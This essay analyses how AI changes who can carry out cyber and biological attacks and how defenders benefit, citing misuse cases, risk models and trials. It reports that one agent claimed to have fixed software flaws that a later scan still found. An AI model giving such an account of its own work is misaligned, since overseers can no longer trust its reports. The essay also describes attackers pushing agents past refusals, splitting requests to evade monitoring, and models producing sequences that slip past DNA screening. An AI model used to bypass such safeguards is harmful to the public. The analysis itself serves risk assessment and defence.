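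| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, 2026 | ran groups of agents in parallel | about 50 organisations targeted |
| Low-skilled attacker in Indonesia, 2026 | prodded the model to keep trying | several government sites and some companies breached |
| Amateur, 2026 | gave vague instructions | 14 companies breached |

Anthropic disclosed the first case in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used Claude Code to carry out attacks instead of just asking it for advice, and people stepped in only at a few important moments. The group resembles the expert who supervises many agents in Ide and Talamàs's model, because the AI mainly saved skilled people labour. The attackers still had to build a system to run the agents, and most of the attacks failed. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent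 Cyber Breach* gives the number of successes only as "a small number of cases".

By September 2026, the same way of working had spread to every kind of attacker that Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and describes individuals running campaigns against many victims, which would have needed several specialists a year earlier. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, adds that none of the break-ins relied on a new technique. In these cases, AI seems to have let a few people run more attacks, without enabling any kind of attack that experts couldn't already carry out.

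The group with two undergraduates may be an exception. In a month, one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible software flaws that were previously unknown. Finding such flaws used to be work for specialists, but these still need to be confirmed. The students also may not have been novices, since a computer science student can be a very good hacker.

The last two cases are better evidence about unskilled attackers. The security company CrowdStrike reported the Indonesian case, according to *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, an article on the Belarusian technology site kv.by. The attacker relied on more than 800 sets of instructions for Claude Code, mostly published by other people, and sometimes had to push the model to continue. So he still contributed persistence, but his expertise came from both the model and the people who had published the instructions.

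The amateur who breached 14 companies relied on Claude and OpenAI's Codex agent. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that he also left gaping holes in his own work. The agents apparently supplied the ability to break in without making him careful. His carelessness may be why the public knows about him, and a more cautious beginner with the same agents might never make the news.

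Google's security researchers have found similar changes from the victims' side. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes criminals and suspected state-linked spies who let agents carry out whole stages of live attacks. In at least one operation, an agent turned a newly published software fix into an attack on systems that hadn't installed it, without needing human help. The agents worked fast but left traces that made them easier to catch.

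The same article gives a reason not to assume that every AI-written attack tool works. After fixes for two flaws came out in October, people posted hundreds of programs online that supposedly exploited the flaws. The programs didn't work, but security staff still had to check each one. Language models had made it easy to write programs that looked like attacks, and the people who posted them either couldn't tell that they didn't work or didn't care.

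These accounts differ from the findings of Hughes and colleagues, who saw little disruption from AI in criminal forums up to the end of 2025. Agents improved a great deal in the following months, so both findings could be right for their time. But Anthropic says its cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse. CrowdStrike and Google sell protection against attacks, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming cases, though it doesn't make those cases false.

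### What 832 banned accounts can show

In a larger Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded what each user asked Claude to do and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm.

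Most of these people used AI to prepare. About 67% wrote malicious software with it, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers do more advanced work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

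Skill seemed to make surprisingly little difference. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. After Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score to avoid circularity, skill's correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in risk. One would expect a weak relationship like this if AI supplies most of the expertise, as the agent equation assumes.

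Problems with the measurements could also produce a weak relationship. Claude judged each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, which is hard when an agent does much of the work. A beginner might seem more capable than he is, and an expert might be mistaken for a beginner because he delegates everything. The number of techniques someone tries is also a poor indicator of whether the attack worked, and the score isn't a count of victims.

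The way the sample was selected may matter even more. Anthropic can ban only the people it catches, and the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify. The sample therefore leaves out people who hide their purpose well, people who use a model that runs on their own computer, and beginners who ask two questions and give up.

Such selection can make a strong link between skill and danger look weaker. Suppose that 80 out of 100 skilled attackers are dangerous, but only 20 out of 100 unskilled ones. A company catches 80% of the dangerous unskilled attackers, because they do alarming things openly, but only 20% of all the others. It would catch 20 skilled attackers, 16 of them dangerous, and 32 unskilled attackers, also 16 of them dangerous. Among those caught, 80% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the unskilled ones would be dangerous, a gap of 30 percentage points, compared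 with 60 among all attackers.

The bias could go the other way if Anthropic is better at spotting skilled groups, perhaps because those groups run larger operations. Nobody can correct for the bias without knowing who escaped detection. Investigators who start from the victims, as CrowdStrike and Google often do, can find attackers whatever model they used. But they mostly see attacks that got far enough to be noticed, and they may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent carried out the attack.

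## What each model predicts about attackers

The number of attacks depends on who wants to attack as well as who can. A simple formula combines the two. For each group of people, such as novices or experts, multiply the number of people by the share who are willing to attack and by their chance of success, then add up the groups:

*expected attacks = sum over groups of (people × share willing × chance of success)*

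If a town has 10,000 residents, one in a thousand would burgle a house given the chance, and one in ten of those would manage to get in, the formula gives one burglary.

AI mainly changes people's chance of succeeding at an attack, and the models of uplift differ on whose chance rises. They can therefore predict very different numbers of attackers from the same population with the same motives.

### Many novices, few experts

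Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with biology doctorates. Willing novices would therefore outnumber willing experts by about 1,500 to one. Novices would carry out most of the successful attacks once their chance of success exceeded 1/1,500 of the experts'. If experts succeeded half the time, novices would only need to succeed more than once in 3,000 attempts for this to happen.

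No practical trial could detect a success rate that low. Even if all 153 novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had failed, their true success rate could still have been as high as 2%, about sixty times the rate at which novices would start to carry out most of the successful attacks. That rate is also based on the number of attacks, not the number of deaths. If an expert's attack killed a hundred times as many people as a novice's, novices would have to succeed at least a fifteenth as often as experts to cause as many deaths.

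Critics of the focus on novices reply that trained people will become dangerous first. Someone with partial training may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, and knows how to ask for them. Such people may have been capable for years by the time a trial shows complete beginners succeeding, so the trial would be a late warning. The critics add that past attackers had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher.

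Both sides could be right, because one predicts who most attackers will eventually be and the other predicts who will attack first. But experts who can already do a task can't provide an early warning about it, because AI doesn't change whether they can do it. The people to watch are those who can almost do the task without AI, and there are a lot of them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and enough money to attempt an attack, compared with about 150,000 who have a doctorate in laboratory biology.

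The record of past attackers is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only trained people could get far with a biological weapon, the known attackers would be trained even if most people willing to attack weren't. Records of people who tried are more useful. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a science or engineering degree. By his estimates, people without such a degree outnumber those with one by about ten to one, so graduates were heavily overrepresented. But 13 cases is a very small sample, and it leaves out attempts that nobody noticed.

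### Are skilled people more willing or less?

The figures of 300 and 0.2 are based on the assumption that willingness is unrelated to skill, whereas Righetti assumes the two are related. He models individuals or very small groups trying to start an epidemic, and splits their chance of success into the chance of making a virus in a laboratory and the chance of then overcoming obstacles outside it, such as the police. He also considers a future AI system that would enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help people plan attacks.

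| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Willing per million per year, without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Willing per million per year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
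| Share of expected attacks, without AI | 70% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of expected attacks, with AI | 18% | 63% | 19% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the others. Without AI, the smallest group would carry out most attacks, but with AI, most attackers would be graduates who are neither laboratory biologists nor complete novices. In Righetti's own simulations, the chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15% a year without this AI and 1.0% with it, though the second figure ranges from 0.15% to 13%.

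These shares depend heavily on the assumption that biologists are ten times as willing as other graduates. If everyone were as willing as the other graduates, the biologists' share without AI would fall from 70% to 13%. Righetti assumes biologists are more willing because they are more aware that such an attack is possible, and because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. But he has little direct evidence about willingness. He relies partly on comparisons with other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents, and expects the willingness ratio to be among the hardest numbers to estimate.

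Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, gives a reason to expect the opposite. He distinguishes skill, which is what people know how to do, from ability, which is what they can get done. The two went together until computers began to separate them. Script kiddies had some ability without skill, and AI gives much more ability to many more unskilled people. He points out that people with ability but no skill are often outsiders whom professional norms don't restrain. He thinks doctors, for example, rarely murder because their long training also teaches them a moral code.

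A commenter on the essay suggested that training also filters out dangerous people, because teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous and many people who want to hurt others lack the self-discipline for ten years of study. If so, skilled people are less willing to attack mainly because of who becomes skilled, and teaching ethics to everyone else wouldn't have the same effect.

Schneier and Righetti could both be right. Biologists may be less violent than other people on average, while violent biologists may be much more likely than other violent people to think of using a virus. AI could weaken both tendencies. People who rely on it skip the training that instils norms or filters out dangerous students. It could also make an attack seem feasible to someone who would not otherwise have considered one. Righetti's scenario allows for this second effect by doubling the willingness of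 everyone except the biologists.

Dario Amodei fears that AI will give people who already want to cause mass deaths the ability to do so, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it", as he writes in an essay that Transformer quotes. Righetti's central estimates of the annual risk imply that the chance of at least one epidemic of this kind in thirty years would be about 4% without the AI he describes and 26% with it.

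### When every step has to work

Most attacks require several things to go right. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that someone with a 50% chance of completing each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. She argues that AI helps with planning, but most of the other steps are physical, so the overall odds remain very low. The table shows how the chance of finishing changes if AI improves some or all of the steps.

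| Chance of success at each of seven steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 50% at all seven | 0.8% |
| 90% at three, 50% at four | 4.6% |
| 70% at all seven | 8% |
| 90% at all seven | 48% |
| 90% at six, 5% at one | 2.7% |

The last row shows that a single step AI doesn't help with can cancel most of the gain. Even perfect help with the other six steps could raise the chance of finishing to only 5%.

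The overall risk can still be high when each person's chance of success is low. In the second row, AI helps with only three steps but makes success nearly six times as likely, so if the same number of people tried, there would be nearly six times as many successful attacks.

These calculations also assume that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely, which is often wrong. Suppose half of attackers are capable and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average is still 50% per step, but about 24% of all attackers finish all seven steps, instead of 0.8%. Righetti's reviewers raised this problem, and he increased his estimate of how often people who could make a virus would overcome the remaining obstacles. He notes that the adjustment makes sense only if success reflects skill or effort more than luck.

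People can also retry failed steps. With three attempts at each step, someone with a 50% chance per attempt would finish all seven steps 39% of the time, although every attempt takes time and may attract attention. Many people would give up before finishing. Righetti estimates that about 32% of would-be attackers who put in a month's work would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. On those figures, an AI system that cut a six-month project to three months would double the number of people who lasted long enough to finish, even if it made none of them more skilled.

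### How fewer steps favour weaker attackers

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain of steps to assess whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In their model, more powerful actors are more likely to pass each step, but they are much rarer. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the most likely culprit would be a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

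In a simplified example, a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, powerful actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 2% |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 | 16% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 4 | 100 | 6.6 | 94% |

Removing a step makes weak actors ten times as likely to succeed but hardly changes powerful actors' chances. An AI agent that does two of the seven steps could therefore change the typical attacker from a government laboratory to an amateur. An adviser could have a similar effect without removing any steps. If it doubled weak actors' chance at each of the seven steps to 20%, their expected successes would rise from 0.1 to about 13.

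A single very hard step could reverse this. In the five-step case, if weak actors had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing one of the steps, their expected successes would fall from 10 to 0.01. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that one much harder step could invalidate their conclusion. AI's effect on the hardest step therefore matters most, and an average score across all the steps can't show it.

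### Four models, four kinds of attacker

The invented country from the earlier examples has 1,000,000 novices (skill 5), 10,000 intermediates (skill 40) and 100 experts (skill 80). An attack takes a skill of at least 70. Suppose one person in 10,000 in each group is willing to attack, and every attacker with enough skill succeeds.

| | Expected attackers | Typical attacker | Highest skill anyone reaches | When AI enables intermediates, then novices |
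|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.01 | expert | 80 | – |
| Multiplier (*m* = 2) | 1 | intermediate | 160 | *m* = 1.75, then 14 |
| Added knowledge (*k* = 30) | 1 | intermediate | 110 | *k* = 30, then 65 |
| Levelling (*a* = 75, *b* = 0.8) | 0.01 | expert | 80 | *b* = 0.86, then 0.93 |
| Agent (*a* = 75) | 101 | novice | 80 | both at *a* = 70 |

If AI multiplies expertise, attackers remain few and fairly skilled, but the worst of them can do much more harm. If it adds knowledge instead, there are just as few attackers, and the worst harm increases less. If AI levels expertise, nothing changes at first, but a small further improvement then produces a great many novice attackers. An AI agent also produces a great many novice attackers, but all at once.

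The agent in the table doesn't increase the worst harm. An agent with a skill of 90 would produce the same 101 expected attackers, but all of them could do things that no expert in the country can do now.

The last column shows when trained people would provide an early warning. If AI multiplies expertise, intermediates would become capable three doublings of *m* before novices. The gap would be much shorter if AI levels expertise. If capable agents do the whole job, there would be no gap, so watching intermediates for signs of danger would give no extra time. The argument that novice trials give warning too late is therefore strongest if AI multiplies expertise.

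Different kinds of attack can follow different models. In hacking, an agent quickly solved challenges that most people using chatbots had failed to solve, which suggests that hacking will move closer to the predictions in the agent's row. Laboratory work still requires practical skill, so people with some practical training are likely to become capable before complete novices, as the multiplier and added-knowledge models predict.

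For hacking, the formula also needs a term for the number of attacks each person makes, because one person with agents can attack dozens of organisations. Attacks that use the same agent aren't independent, however, even when different people launch them, and they may succeed or fail together. Another commenter on Schneier's essay argued that it doesn't matter how many more script kiddies there are, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is too strong, since agents' results vary and their users can give them different instructions.

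### Why attacks might stay rare

Sceptics doubt that many people who are willing to attack would choose the weapons AI companies worry about most. In Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity practitioners describe diseases as bad weapons. An attacker can't control when or where a disease spreads, and can't vaccinate his own side without revealing the plan. Guns, bombs and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable, and AI makes planning those easier too, so AI may not give anyone a reason to switch to biological weapons.

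This applies best to groups with political aims and supporters to protect. Righetti notes that people acting alone may be more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer allies to endanger. A few people may want a weapon because it would spread out of control.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* adds that terrorist groups tend to avoid new methods, because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. Untrained attackers also often fail because of stress or bad planning, which advice doesn't fix. CSIS therefore expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, but doesn't expect a large increase in sophisticated attacks. This is close to what the added-knowledge model predicts when *k* is small.

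Existing groups may gain more than newcomers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, who said it had used AI since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. These people already had weapons and combat experience, as the multiplier model requires. Their accounts can't show how much the group would have improved without AI. But they support a complaint by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, that the field pays too much attention to the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to organised groups and states.

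The rarity of past attacks can't settle how much AI will matter, because either low willingness or a low chance of success could explain it. If one American in a million is willing to attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the formula gives 0.03 attacks. It gives the same number if only one in 100 million is willing but each has a 1 in 100 chance. If AI then raised everyone's chance to 10%, there would be 30 attacks in the first case and 0.3 in the second. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* favours the view that many people would be motivated but technological limits have held them back. Olvera's practitioners put more weight on the lack of demand for such weapons.

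Counting the people who are already capable might help, but estimates vary widely. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Michael Montague, who also wrote the reply to Sandberg and Nelson, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone doing it at night.

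Even if the higher count is right, the lack of attacks isn't very reassuring. Ten thousand capable people over 25 years make 250,000 person-years. If one in a million capable people were willing to attack each year, we would expect only 0.25 attacks over that period, so seeing none would be unsurprising. At the same rate, 100 million newly capable people would include 100 attackers a year.

### Predictions that events could test

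The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It counts a terrorist attack as major if the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. It predicts that the attackers will use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained some of the reasoning in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

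Casper thinks there are credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now". He is most confident about hacking. Open models tend to be about six months behind closed ones, so he expects an open model to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around the end of 2026. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research on them and no major incident has happened yet.

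The prediction about the type of AI model concerns access, so it could come true under any of the four models of uplift. It matters most if AI acts as an agent, because attackers would then need almost nothing except access. The definition sets a minimum amount of harm but, as Casper describes it, no minimum contribution from AI. The first such event could therefore be caused by an experienced gang that used a chatbot to save time or by a beginner who left everything to an agent. To learn which model of uplift the event supports, investigators would have to find out what the attackers could have done without AI.

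## What each model predicts about defence

Defenders can use the same AI systems as attackers, and the models make different predictions about which defenders gain. A bank with two hundred security specialists and a medical clinic whose only technician works one day a week illustrate the difference.

If AI multiplies expertise, the bank gains far more than the clinic, and the overall advantage goes to whichever side has more experts, which may well be the defenders. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that well-paid software jobs draw people away from crime and that a shortage of trained attackers has kept many vulnerable companies safe. But the defenders' experts are concentrated in large companies, and attackers can target the clinic instead.

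If AI supplies the same knowledge to everyone, it helps a clinic that lacked that knowledge more than a bank that already had it. If AI levels expertise, it also helps organisations with weak security staff, because the clinic's technician rises most of the way to the AI's level while the bank's specialists gain little. But levelling improves the skills of weak attackers in the same way.

With agents, both sides can have the same knowledge, so the outcome depends on who deploys them first and acts on what they find. An attacker can deploy an agent immediately. A clinic's agent might find the same flaw the same morning, but somebody still has to agree to shut down the appointment system and install the fix.

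### Why fixing matters more as tools improve

Murphy and Stone cite a result by Garfinkel and Dafoe that greater investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. To see why, suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender have equally good tools, so each has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes a share *f* of the flaws it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one unfixed flaw, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *fp*))¹⁰.

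| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker's chance if the defender fixes everything it finds | If it fixes nine in ten | If it fixes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | over 99% |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because he finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender misses hardly any flaws, and better tools then help him, but only if he fixes nearly all the flaws he finds. A defender who fixes only half of them would have been safer when both sides had poor tools.

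Real organisations are far from fixing everything. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon's figures on flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Staff dealt with each case they reached about as quickly as before, but they had 78% more cases.

Slow patching is more dangerous when attackers have AI agents. If an attacker needs 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and a company takes 43 days to install the fix, the company is exposed for 13 days. If an agent produces the attack in one day, the company is exposed for 42 days. Teaching its staff more about the flaw wouldn't shorten that period. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already.

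AI can also write fixes, but Sistany doubts that this will close the gap, because he thinks most of the work is in figuring out what else a change might break, adapting it to older versions and persuading customers to upgrade. He knows of no published breakdown of this work, so his claim is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

### Trials with security analysts

Researchers have studied AI's help to defenders less than its help to attackers. *From Promise to Peril*, a 2025 review, notes that there is relatively little research on how well language models work for defensive teams. The two largest randomised trials from later that year both involved companies that sell the tools.

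*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent with 167 professional analysts, who sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Most such emails are harmless. One group worked through them in random order. A second group first saw the emails that the agent considered malicious, and was also shown its verdicts and explanations. A third group got the same order as the second without being told that an agent was involved.

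Bono calculated that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they looked only at those the agent had flagged and the agent made no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the agent's sorting and the rest from its verdicts and explanations. This result is closer to the agent model than to the multiplier model. Only 12% of the original emails were malicious, so hiding the harmless ones leaves an analyst with about an eighth as many to read, however skilled she is.

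The agent didn't make analysts better at catching its mistakes. Bono changed some verdicts so that the agent called malicious emails harmless. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed the emails 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. With the less accurate agent, analysts raised far fewer false alarms but didn't catch a larger share of the malicious emails. An attacker who learns to write emails that the agent calls harmless could use them against every organisation that relies on it.

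The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran the other trial with the company Dropzone AI. It randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two security alerts with or without Dropzone's product. Those with AI were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on one alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the other. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports similar gains from a research tool that suggests which information to look at. Non-experts who used it classified alerts 21% more accurately and took 24% less time.

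None of these results shows whether novices gained more than experts. The Cloud Security Alliance recruited people with varying experience, but its announcement gives only overall results. Bono adjusted for experience when estimating the agent's effect on accuracy, but that doesn't show whether the effect varied with experience. So there is fairly good evidence that AI helps analysts with routine work, but almost none on whether it levels expertise or multiplies it.

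### Trials of repair

There is even less evidence on people repairing software with AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with 60 freelance programmers, but so far only a pilot with eight doctoral students has been reported. Participants took 13.8 minutes per repair with AI and 15.6 without it, and 50% of repairs passed the security tests with AI, compared with 44% without. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the model, GPT-4o mini, was old and weak by 2026.

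Tests of agents working alone suggest that skilled defenders still have an advantage, because someone has to check the agents' repairs. *VulnBump* (2026) tested whether agents could replace outdated components that contained known flaws without breaking the program. Claude Code failed 124 times, and in 70 of those cases it reported fixing flaws that a new scan still found. The bank would probably run that scan, but the clinic might not know to.

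But this checking doesn't have to depend on a person's skill. When Claude Code could use a security scanner, its failures fell to 69. A specialised repair agent failed only 30 times, and in 21 of those it broke the program or its tests, which people are likely to notice. Tools that check their own work could therefore reduce experts' advantage and bring AI's effect closer to levelling.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests between attacking and defending agents. The defenders fixed 54.3% of flaws, and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a sizeable advantage for either side.

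### Thirteen companies with a stronger model

The best field evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for defensive work. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared thirteen of these organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. He measured the flaws that became public in each company's products.

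These disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese companies, rising by about 36 a month per company from an average of 29. Disclosures of severe flaws increased even more. At the companies that got access, their own teams found about 4 flaws a month per company beforehand and 32 afterwards.

The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese companies were mostly much smaller and operated under different disclosure rules. They could also use other AI models, so the comparison measures what Mythos added to ordinary tools. When Mosk used 26 large companies from outside China and stopped in May, after which some of them may have got access, the increase was about 40% and less certain. Mythos probably helped the companies that had access find more flaws, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison.

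Vendors didn't take longer to fix the flaws that outside researchers reported to them, and Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk measured how quickly vendors produced fixes, while Sistany's figures describe how quickly other organisations installed them, so the two results don't conflict.

Mosk's measure also leaves out flaws that nobody has yet fixed or disclosed, and there may be many. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. Anthropic concluded that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and fix flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had confirmed fixes for 97. Many of those reports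 were only weeks old, and vendors often get 90 days to prepare a fix, so the low number doesn't mean the projects ignored the rest. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* criticises Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to judge its figures.

It is less clear whether anyone became safer. The share of newly disclosed flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese companies. But the number of flaws that attackers used within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month across the thirteen companies. The share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Publishing the extra flaws doesn't seem to have caused a surge in attacks, although the estimates can't rule out an increase smaller than a doubling. There is also no evidence yet that it prevented any attacks. Mosk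 expects any benefit to take time, since attackers had probably prepared many of the year's attacks before the project began.

All thirteen organisations have skilled staff, so the study can't show whether they gained more than weaker ones would have. It does suggest that some of the benefit spread to other companies, perhaps because AI freed independent researchers to look for flaws in their software instead. Researchers who had specialised in the thirteen companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after April, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. Part of that shift may have begun before April.

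### Organisations with few security staff

Murphy and Stone call poorly defended organisations "trailing-edge". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such businesses may have been safe mainly because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Cheap agents make attacking them more worthwhile, even if the agents never match a human expert.

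The levelling model predicts that these organisations have the most to gain from AI, but the little evidence there is suggests the opposite. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved over two million dollars per breach on average and detected breaches sooner. But extensive users probably also have better staff and larger budgets, so AI may explain only part of the difference. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), which discusses mid-sized German firms, argues that AI works best for defenders who already keep good records of their equipment and accounts. On this view, AI "amplifies both strengths and weaknesses", so it acts as a multiplier on the whole organisation, not just its staff.

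The same paper suggests that small firms share a security service. Garicano's hierarchy shows why agents could make this cheaper. An outside expert would handle only the alerts that agents can't resolve. If agents improve from resolving 60% of alerts to 85%, the share that reaches her falls from 40% to 15%, and she can look after more than two and a half times as many clinics. Each clinic would still have to let her install fixes promptly.

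### Why biology relies more on physical controls

In computer security, attackers and vendors can use the same search to find flaws, which attackers exploit and vendors repair. A vendor can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. Nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system that quickly. Researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and people have to agree to take it. AI might speed up the vaccine's design, but the other steps could still take months while a disease spreads.

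Biological defence can, however, restrict access to physical materials, which hackers mostly don't need. Murphy and Stone point out that a cyberattack requires only a laptop, while making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Because these checks don't depend on what the customer knows, they can stop an expert, a novice with a chatbot or the user of an agent, as long as they need the material.

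Controls on materials therefore work under all four models. They become more important as AI removes other obstacles, because one very hard step still limits the whole process.

Controls on materials fail when the attacker already has legitimate access, as a trained researcher might. This matters most if AI multiplies expertise, because the people who gain most are then the most likely to work in a laboratory. AI could also weaken screening. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that current models can create genetic sequences that evade screening software. Screening also does nothing if a supplier doesn't use it. Most hacking has no equivalent control, because the materials are ordinary computers and internet connections.

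### Refusals, monitoring and checks on users

The effectiveness of other safeguards depends more on who gains from AI. Refusing to provide dangerous knowledge works best under the added-knowledge and levelling models, where attackers succeed because the AI supplies something they lack. It is less effective under the multiplier model, because a skilled attacker can ask for harmless-looking pieces and assemble them herself, and may need help only with ordinary programming.

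Refusals also hinder defenders. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that defenders may need to attack their own systems to test them, so it recommends weighing a request's defensive benefit. If AI multiplies expertise, skilled defenders lose the most from blanket refusals.

Monitoring works better for agents than for chat assistants. A company that hosts an agent can see it scan a network, try passwords and copy files, whether its user is a novice or an expert. With a chat assistant, the company sees only the conversation, because the user carries out the attack elsewhere. Even with a full record, the company may not be able to tell what a user intends, since a hired security tester and a criminal can give an agent the same instructions. An attacker can also split the work across several accounts.

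Both safeguards fail if the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because the developer can't see what he does and he can undo any training to refuse. Schneier thinks having the large companies report malicious requests might gain a few months at best. He also doubts that developers could remove the dangerous ability from the models, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to attack.

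Verifying users means finding out who they are before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. It works best under the multiplier model, because the people who gain most are relatively few and often have an employer or university that can vouch for them. If agents make everyone capable, verification can still keep novices away from hosted models, but a novice with one leaked account or downloaded model could gain the full capability.

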